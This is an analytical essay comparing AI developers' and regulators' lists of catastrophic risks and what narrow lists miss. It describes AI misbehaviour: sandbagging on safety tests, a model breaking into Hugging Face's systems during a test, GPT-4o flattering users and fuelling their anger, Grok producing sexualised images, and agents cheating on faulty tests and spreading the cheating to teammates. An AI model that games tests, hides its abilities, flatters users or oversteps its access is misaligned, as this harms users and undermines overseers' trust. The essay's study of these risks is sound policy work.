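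Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs strong safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI should halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. A model that reached High in self-improvement alone would need only tighter security.

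OpenAI also has five *research categories* for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all the criteria. These are the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, survive and spread without human help, undermine safeguards, help with nuclear or radiological weapons, and *sandbag*, which means doing badly on safety tests on purpose. OpenAI studies how these capabilities might cause harm and how to measure them, but it has not set High or Critical thresholds for them.

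### What the criteria exclude

Requiring a danger to be "plausible" excludes few that people have already described, but every one that nobody has thought of. The first version of OpenAI's policy, published in 2023, included a process for identifying unknown risks. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises the newer version for downgrading and excluding key risks, and favours treating unknown dangers as a category without having to identify them first. A company can't write a test for a harm it can't describe, but it can pay people to look for unexpected dangers and reserve some of its budget to deal with them.

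"Measurable" is the hardest criterion to defend, because it depends on how good the tests are, not on how dangerous the capability is. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to a research category partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Its better reason was that a would-be bomb-maker still needs fissile material and specialised equipment. But it also left long-range autonomy and self-replication in the research categories because its accounts of how they would cause harm were not mature enough. Those capabilities matter a great deal for loss of control, which many people consider the worst danger.

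A model that sandbags, or hides its abilities, makes every category harder to measure, so a company that applied the criterion literally would drop categories just as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI plans to avoid this by finding tests that overcome sandbagging or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can really do.

How well a harm can be measured is a sensible basis for choosing between a pre-release test and some other tool, but it shouldn't determine how much the harm matters. A developer that can't test for mass unemployment could still share data on how businesses use its models.

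The "severe" criterion doesn't depend on probability, beyond requiring a plausible scenario. A failure mode with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 5,000 people could qualify, while one certain to kill 500 might not. OpenAI also gives no period over which to count the harm, so it's unclear whether a failure mode that killed 500 people every year, and so 5,000 in a decade, would qualify.

The "net new" criterion usefully fixes its baseline at 2021. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small steps could add up to a large danger without any single step counting as net new. But the criterion may exclude harms that AI makes more common. Suppose a type of crime already kills 100,000 people a year and AI raises the total by 5%. The extra 5,000 deaths would be a severe harm, but criminals could already kill people this way without AI. OpenAI's wording about scale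 and cost might still cover this case, so the outcome depends heavily on who applies the criterion.

The last criterion leaves out most gradual harms, such as growing inequality or emotional dependence on chatbots. A good argument for this is that people can notice a gradual harm and respond before it gets much worse. However, they may not agree it is happening until it is hard to reverse. One expert in the Delphi study described the loss of human judgement through overreliance in roughly these terms. The word "irremediable" could cover such cases only if somebody could show in advance that no remedy would work.

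OpenAI applied the criteria generously to self-improvement. It justified tracking this capability by saying that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". That may well be true, but a similar argument would also justify tracking persuasion, since AI-driven propaganda could help a government take power and then abolish elections. The criteria are therefore more a guide to OpenAI's judgement than a test that would give everyone the same list.

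### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was a tracked category in the 2023 version, but OpenAI moved it out of the policy in 2025. OpenAI believed many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and it said persuasion risks did not fit the policy's criteria, which require a specific level of severe harm. It said it would continue to prohibit political manipulation with its products, investigate influence campaigns, study the emotional effects of its models, and support laws and technical standards for showing where AI-generated content comes from.

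The first reason is partly right. A laboratory test can show whether a model writes persuasive messages, but the damage from a propaganda campaign also depends on who pays for it, which platforms carry it and whether voters believe it. Monitoring accounts for campaigns may be more useful than another test before release. But this is an argument about which safeguard to use, and OpenAI's policy could have made monitoring the safeguard for a tracked category.

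Google DeepMind made the opposite decision five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company based the threshold on its own research into how AI systems manipulate people. Whether a risk can be measured therefore depends partly on whether a company has worked on measuring it.

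### How the law put manipulation back on the list

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and influence campaigns. OpenAI (2026) still describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

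Adding manipulation to the list has had a limited effect. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Most of the tiers for loss of control are exploratory too. A law can make a company name a risk before anyone has a good way to assess it, which could still be worthwhile if it prompts the company to develop one.

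#### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign it must always assess the four risks that OpenAI later adopted. They must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and assess any that they judge to be *systemic*, meaning roughly that a powerful model could spread the harm widely across the EU.

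WHO similarly names priority pathogens for epidemics and also recommends research on whole families of pathogens. The fixed part of the EU list prevents a developer from dropping manipulation just because it is hard to test for. The open-ended part gives developers a reason to look for dangers the drafters missed.

Developers may not look very hard for new risks, since each one they identify creates more work for them. OpenAI's public policy lists only the four compulsory risks, so the open-ended duty has not visibly lengthened its list so far, though the company may have considered others in private. Regulators could improve this by asking developers which risks they considered and rejected, and why.

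#### California's law

California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of events. A catastrophe counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. The law's list excludes manipulation and any cyberattack in which a human hacker directs the model at every step, even if the attack causes $2 billion in damage.

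SB 53 makes safety policies more binding by requiring large developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risks and follow it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet this requirement, so it has a legal duty to follow that policy. Its *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, began as a voluntary promise.

### Other current lists

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its current form in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current in early December. It has four main thresholds:

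- *Known types of weapon*: a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic.
- *New types of weapon*: a model replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a weapon at least as destructive as Covid-19.
- *Sabotage*: a misaligned model has enough access and ability to make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
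- *Automated research*: a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or automation is plausibly a substantial cause of AI progress at double its earlier rate.

None of the four is specifically about cyberattacks, although automated research could speed up the development of many kinds of weapon. Anthropic writes that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that it wants to concentrate on its highest-priority catastrophic risks. The company addresses other harms through its rules for users and its research on social effects, and California's requirements in a separate document.

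A short list of failure modes doesn't guarantee strict commitments. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take itself from the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about such limits to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

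Disputes about measurement also remain when the list is short. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models independently, agreed with Anthropic that the company's models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

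#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Flynn and colleagues also describe how the company will deal with misaligned models that might resist human control. Once a model reaches a relevant threshold, the company must make a detailed argument that the risk is manageable before it releases the model to the public. For models with advanced AI research capabilities, it must also do this before large-scale internal use.

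In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to detect less extreme risks sooner. This seems like a good compromise because the company can still reserve its most expensive safeguards for severe harms.

#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute's work is broader than the list in Peter Kyle's February 2025 letter. Its May 2025 research agenda covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological science, crime and autonomous AI systems, as well as how AI influences people and how well society can cope with its effects. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes findings about people who use chatbots for emotional support. So an institute's researchers can continue to study some slower, less dramatic harms even when the government tells it to concentrate on security. Bias in hiring or lending remains outside the UK institute's main programme.

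### How bad a harm has to be

The lists differ more in their severity thresholds than in the dangers they name.

| List | Harm that counts | Includes manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident | Yes, without tiers |
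| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Existential threats or destabilisation of global systems | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Severe harm, without a single numerical cut-off | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm in the EU, without a single numerical cut-off | Yes |

If "thousands" means 2,000 deaths and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the thresholds in OpenAI's voluntary policy are 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money than those in its legal policy. Both policies also set a higher threshold for financial harm than for deaths when a life is valued at $10 million, the figure US regulators use. At that value, the voluntary policy's $200 billion is equivalent to 20,000 deaths, ten times its threshold of 2,000, and the legal policy's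 $1 billion is equivalent to 100 deaths, twice its threshold of 50.

The harm a higher threshold leaves out depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they become deadlier. Suppose that raising the minimum death toll tenfold leaves a tenth as many events. Events that kill 50 to 2,000 people would then cause the same expected deaths as events that kill 2,000 to 80,000, so a threshold of 2,000 deaths would leave out a lot of harm. If very deadly events are more common than that, most of the expected harm comes from the worst disasters, and the higher threshold leaves out much less of it. Nobody has enough data on AI disasters to know which is true.

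Lowering the threshold seems to have changed little about what OpenAI tests for. The *Frontier Governance Framework*'s upper two tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. A model that could help a hacker cause $1 billion in damage, but not $200 billion, might therefore fall within the legal policy's definition of risk without reaching a tier that calls for stronger safeguards.

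### The 21 categories that OpenAI deprioritised

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared OpenAI's voluntary policy with the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. They found that OpenAI had deprioritised 21 of them for evaluation and asked for only some of the possible tests in the other three: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and governance failure. For example, the policy doesn't call for testing whether models help people develop lethal autonomous weapons or powerful explosives.

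The figure of 21 makes OpenAI's coverage look slightly worse than it is, because OpenAI called for some research on three of those subdomains (competitive dynamics, AI pursuing its own goals, and lack of robustness). That leaves 18 with neither evaluation nor research. Counting subdomains also treats them as equally important, which supporters of a focused programme reject. Of the five risks that the Delphi panel rated most severe, OpenAI's policy calls for some evaluation of two and some research on a third. The other two, power centralisation and false information, get neither. This is better coverage than 3 out of 24 suggests, but power centralisation is a large omission.

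OpenAI had already answered in a footnote to the policy, writing that its wider "safety stack" addresses many less severe harms and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Safety* page provides some evidence for this. It lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from October 2026, neither of which depended on a tracked category.

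This is evidence that OpenAI doesn't ignore other harms, but it doesn't show that they get comparable treatment. OpenAI's published policy sets a level of biological weapons capability at which the company must add safeguards before releasing a model. The policy sets no such level for a model that encourages self-harm, so outsiders have less to hold the company to.

Coggins and colleagues also object that the policy doesn't strictly require any evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive decides how much money to spend on the work and can overrule the internal safety advisers, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, although it must first announce the change and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Voluntary policies in general have these problems, and a longer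 list wouldn't fix them if the chief executive could still ignore it.

### What focus has achieved

#### Thresholds that lead to action

The main practical advantage of a short list is that a company can decide in advance what to do when a danger appears. OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026, when tests of a model named Astra meant it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated testing environments, limits on network access, closer monitoring, and a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

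OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the threshold. In testing, it had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model.

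That is a big improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate programs to detect misuse, and it restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs for longer. The halt was partial, and OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough to continue. Even so, a general duty to consider every risk would probably have done less, because it wouldn't have set how dangerous a model had to be before work stopped.

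#### A trial with 153 novices

Focus also makes it easier to justify expensive experiments. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either with or without AI models. The participants attempted real laboratory tasks that resemble the steps needed to make a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

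The trial is much better evidence than a written test, because someone can know the right answer and still be unable to keep cells alive in a dish. But only about nine people completed the core tasks, so a trial this small would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% to 55%), a difference that was close to statistically significant. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

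Developers had started to strengthen their biological safeguards before these results came out. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. The trial suggests that this was cautious, at least about what novices could do. Caution still makes sense when one mistake could start a pandemic, though the safeguards also block some biologists' legitimate questions.

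A trial like this needs a precise question, such as whether AI helps novices complete certain laboratory tasks. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on almost the same question. A similar trial for a broad duty to protect society would be much harder to design, and a company with two dozen priorities might not pay for one.

### Do broad duties cost too much?

Critics of broad duties argue that such duties spread testing too thinly. Suppose a developer has 24 months of staff time to test a new model. It could spend eight months on each of three dangers or one month on each of 24. If a serious test for help with biological weapons takes six months, the broader plan would test the model's most dangerous capability poorly. Each test also takes time to set up, so covering more dangers leaves less time for the testing itself.

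The argument is weaker when tests take little effort. An automated test for biased answers might take a few days to run, and the developer can reuse it for the next model. A law can also require companies to check most risks briefly and investigate only the worst thoroughly, as Google DeepMind now does to some extent with its two kinds of capability level. The argument also assumes a fixed budget, but a company may hire more testers to meet a legal duty.

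The evidence on compliance costs is thin. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. That is 5% to 9% of the system's value, which could matter to a small company. But these were forecasts, and they concern products such as hiring software. They are little help in estimating the cost to a company that trains the most advanced models, for which even a few million euros would be a small expense.

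Delays may be a bigger problem than paperwork. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, whereas those for stand-alone high-risk systems have been delayed by the wait for standards. High-risk systems range from exam marking to border control, so they need many more standards. This is reasonable evidence that breadth slows regulation, although the general-purpose rules also had the advantage of applying to far fewer companies.

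There is little sign so far that a longer list of failure modes weakens work on the worst dangers. OpenAI added manipulation to its legal policy in May 2026 and still imposed its strictest cyber controls to date that August. However, it had barely begun to assess manipulation, so this can't have taken much of its testers' time. A better test would be to compare how thoroughly developers examine biological and cyber risks before and after they start seriously testing for manipulation, but nobody appears to have done this.

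## What does a short list leave out?

In the past two years, mainstream chatbots have encouraged users' anger and doubts, mishandled conversations about suicide, and made sexual images of women and children from ordinary photographs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks none of these dangers. But leaving a danger out matters only if listing it would have changed what the company did, and in each case people knew something about the danger before the harm occurred.

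### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by scoring their replies on several measures and adjusting the models to produce more replies that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this score, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

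The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave had a whole section against sycophancy.

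A longer list of release-blocking tests would probably have stopped OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic model. OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as something its models shouldn't do, but not as something that could block a release. The tests that could block one mostly covered malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to follow progress. It has since added sycophancy tests and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

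A defender of short lists could reply that OpenAI fixed the sycophancy problem within days, which nobody could do after releasing a pathogen. That's a good reason to spend less on preventing sycophancy than on preventing pandemics, but a weak reason to skip a sycophancy test that takes little effort.

### ChatGPT and self-harm

About 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in any given week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). That is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT.

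These figures show how many people might be at risk, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been suicidal without it, and some may have got help because of it. The figures are also uncertain because the conversations are rare. Suppose a detector checks a million users, of whom 1,500 are planning suicide. If it catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, it will flag about 1,200 people correctly and 1,000 by mistake.

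Self-harm was already among OpenAI's standard safety tests, so a longer list would not have added it. The tests may not have been close enough to how people use the product. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and it lists long conversations as an area to improve. It later built a set of difficult long conversations for testing its models.

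Longer lists might have helped with two related problems. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests. It also compared the August and October versions of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about each subject:

| Subject | Acceptable replies, August | Acceptable replies, October |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
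| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Other mental health emergencies | 27% | 92% |

The subject that OpenAI had been testing for years started well ahead of the other two, which caught up once the company worked on them. This suggests that including a subject in the standard tests makes a difference. The evidence is weak, though, because the three sets of conversations may not be equally difficult, and OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. In a separate review of more than 1,800 replies, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

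### Sexual images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on xAI's social network, X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

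The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, used a broader definition and estimated three million sexualised images of men, women and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, and from this estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500, but that uncertainty doesn't change the overall picture.

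People had warned about this. In August 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups asked American regulators to investigate the "spicy" setting of Grok's image generator, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk’s Grok AI Tool* (2025). A source told CNN, in a report republished by the Californian television station KEYT, that X staff had repeatedly raised concerns about inappropriate content from Grok. Another said that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring".

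xAI had a short list too. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, the day interest in the image editing exploded, covers two categories of risk: malicious use and loss of control. But the company can't blame a narrow set of duties, because X was also subject to a very broad one. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks that their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports under the law had assessed Grok. One of them classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

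A longer list would probably not have prevented the harm. The company had been warned and had a legal duty to look for such risks, but its safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January and later blocked requests to its public account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Reuters has since found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

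An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are better than enforcing the old ones. But a company can't avoid a specific ban by leaving a product out of its report, as it can with a general duty to assess risks.

### Harms that tests of models miss

These cases are not a fair sample, because dangers that companies catch before release rarely make the news. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers a wider range of cases. Hoffmann studied more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database to work out how each harm came about, then checked the resulting categories against 200 more chosen at random.

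| Mechanism | How the harm happens |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm, as with apps that undress people |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's wishes |
| Attack | Someone hacks or manipulates the system |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or is biased |
| Failure of oversight | The people and the system working together fail to prevent harm |
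| Integration harm | Using the system in a particular setting has harmful side effects |

Testing a model before release can reduce misuse and errors. It does little when a hospital gives nurses no time to check a system's advice, or when scheduling software works as intended but leaves shop staff with unpredictable hours. Hoffmann therefore recommends a wide range of safeguards, including rules for the organisations that use AI.

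Hoffmann also found that the risk of harm has so far depended only weakly on how capable a model is, because many incidents involved simple systems built for one purpose. Company frameworks and laws that apply only to the most advanced models will miss those systems. But the finding is much less informative about future catastrophes. No AI system could have automated a sophisticated cyberattack when most of these incidents took place, so the database can't show what happens when a system has that ability.

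### Harms that build up slowly

A short list based on a severity threshold for single events can leave out a harm that does enormous damage in small steps. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is a sudden event, such as an AI system seizing control. An *accumulative* risk is a series of smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, that weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

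Suppose a society's chance of collapse is 1% a year, and that this chance is inversely proportional to its resilience. If ten separate AI harms each reduce its remaining resilience by 5%, it keeps about 60% of its original resilience, and the chance of collapse rises to 1.67% a year. Any one of the harms alone would have raised it by only about 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

But if a collapse killed 100 million people, each of those harms would account for around 50,000 expected deaths a year, easily enough to put it on a list based on expected harm. The example counts against severity thresholds for single events, but it doesn't show that a programme should cover everything.

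The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the real number. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also argues that present harms can make other catastrophes more likely or worse. It proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work. Without such estimates, people could call almost any harm, from deepfakes to spam, a step towards collapse, and a funder would be right to ask for evidence before paying for work on all of them.

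*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow catastrophe without a final shock. Governments listen to their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, work and fight. Companies need workers and customers. If AI systems could replace people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Each step might look sensible, since a firm that refused to automate would lose business to one that automated.

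People can often notice slow harms and correct them, but if AI gradually took away workers' bargaining power, they would have less power to insist on a correction. Waiting until most workers had no bargaining power would be too late. It is still very uncertain whether institutions would stop serving people, since voters could keep their legal rights after losing their jobs.

Experts already seem to consider such dangers serious. The Delphi panel ranked power centralisation and competitive dynamics, which can both build up gradually, among the five most severe risks. A focused programme that followed the panel's ranking would include them. Companies leave them out mainly because they are hard to test for or don't cause immediate damage.

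### Failure modes nobody has listed

No list can include a danger that nobody has thought of. A recent discovery about cheating by AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, is close to an example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by writing code the instructions forbade, so an honest agent would fail it or report the fault.

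In an experiment by Vaid, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a record of their teammates' work, 4% cheated if the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated if it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer that tested its agents one at a time would have concluded that they rarely cheat, and would have greatly underestimated how often they cheat in a team.

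This result has limits. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also greatly reduced cheating in some settings. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second.

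Other researchers had already found that cheating can pass between agents, so this was not a complete surprise. The AI Risk Repository has a subdomain for multi-agent risks, though few of the frameworks it drew on mentioned them. Someone working through all 24 subdomains would at least have had a reason to test agents in groups, which is a point in favour of breadth.

But "multi-agent risks" is too vague to guide testing. A developer could have listed it, checked whether agents collude on prices, and still missed the cheating. Hoffmann's six mechanisms have the same limitation. They covered the incidents in the database, and contagious cheating would presumably fall under "AI failure", but so would thousands of other things.

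A comprehensive programme therefore can't solve the problem just by listing more failure modes. It has to pay people to explore without a fixed target, which a focused programme can also do. A company that tests for three dangers might reserve a tenth of its testers' time for unusual set-ups, such as large teams of agents. Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right share, but the right share is very unlikely to be zero.

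Companies can also find unlisted dangers by watching what happens after release, which is how OpenAI recognised its sycophancy problem. This only works when they can undo the damage. They have to look for irreversible dangers before release, so the reserve should go mostly towards searching for new ways AI could cause severe harm.

### Attackers who switch to another method

If companies guard only a few routes to harm, attackers may use the others. How much this matters depends on what they can do instead. Let b be the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks, s the share of blocked attackers who succeed by another route, and r the harm they do that way as a fraction of what they originally planned. Then:

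share of harm prevented = b(1 − sr)

For scams, r is close to 1, so blocking one method may achieve little if scammers can easily switch to another. Blocking achieves much more against a group that wanted to kill 100,000 people with a pathogen and turns to explosives that kill 100. If a safeguard blocks 80% of such pathogen attacks and every blocked group succeeds with explosives, it still prevents almost 80% of the deaths.

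This objection is therefore fairly weak against short lists of extreme dangers, as long as they include every route to harm on a similar scale. By that standard, OpenAI's policy can reasonably omit tests for help with powerful explosives. Omitting lethal autonomous weapons is harder to defend, because one person might kill far more people with thousands of armed drones than with a bomb.

Attackers also don't always switch to another method, even when they could. Software for making sexual deepfakes existed for years before the Grok scandal. One of the largest sites for them, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. A video takes more effort than an image, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most people who used Grok this way would not have bothered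 with a specialist site. Blocking an easy route can therefore prevent a lot of harm even if a harder one stays open.

Blocking one route to a harm helps less if another is just as easy. When X restricted Grok's public account, the Grok app and website still let people make sexual images in private. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* found that people in the US could still make undressing images in the app after xAI announced further limits. Keeping the images off a public feed probably spared some victims humiliation, but it did not stop people from making them.

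### Who bears the neglected harms

Adding up expected harm ignores who suffers it, and the harms that short lists omit often fall on particular groups. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Hoffmann found that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly affect women and girls. A programme that leaves out bias, such as in hiring or lending systems, leaves the groups those systems disadvantage less protected than everyone else.

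A funder could respond by giving extra weight to harms that fall on disadvantaged people, as some health planners do for the worst off. This would change the order of harms that are close in size, but usually not when one is far larger. If the expected harm of a pandemic is 100 times that of biased software, the software comes first only if harm to its victims counts more than 100 times as much. Pandemics don't affect everyone equally either, and an engineered one would probably kill the most people where health services are weakest.

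The objection has more force for governments. Laws in many countries give people a right not to be discriminated against, and that right gives little protection if the state enforces it only when it has no worse problems to deal with. A private foundation doesn't have this obligation to every citizen, so it can concentrate on pandemics without wronging the victims of biased software, provided somebody else is responsible for protecting them.

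The responsible body may not act in time. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026, and in mid-October it had still not decided whether the company had broken the law. A specialist funder that ignores a harm because regulators are responsible for it should check how quickly they work.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Critics of the focus on catastrophe often claim that it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens among the public. In 2024 they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US.

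In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

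Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after reading about existential threats |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 |
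| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 |

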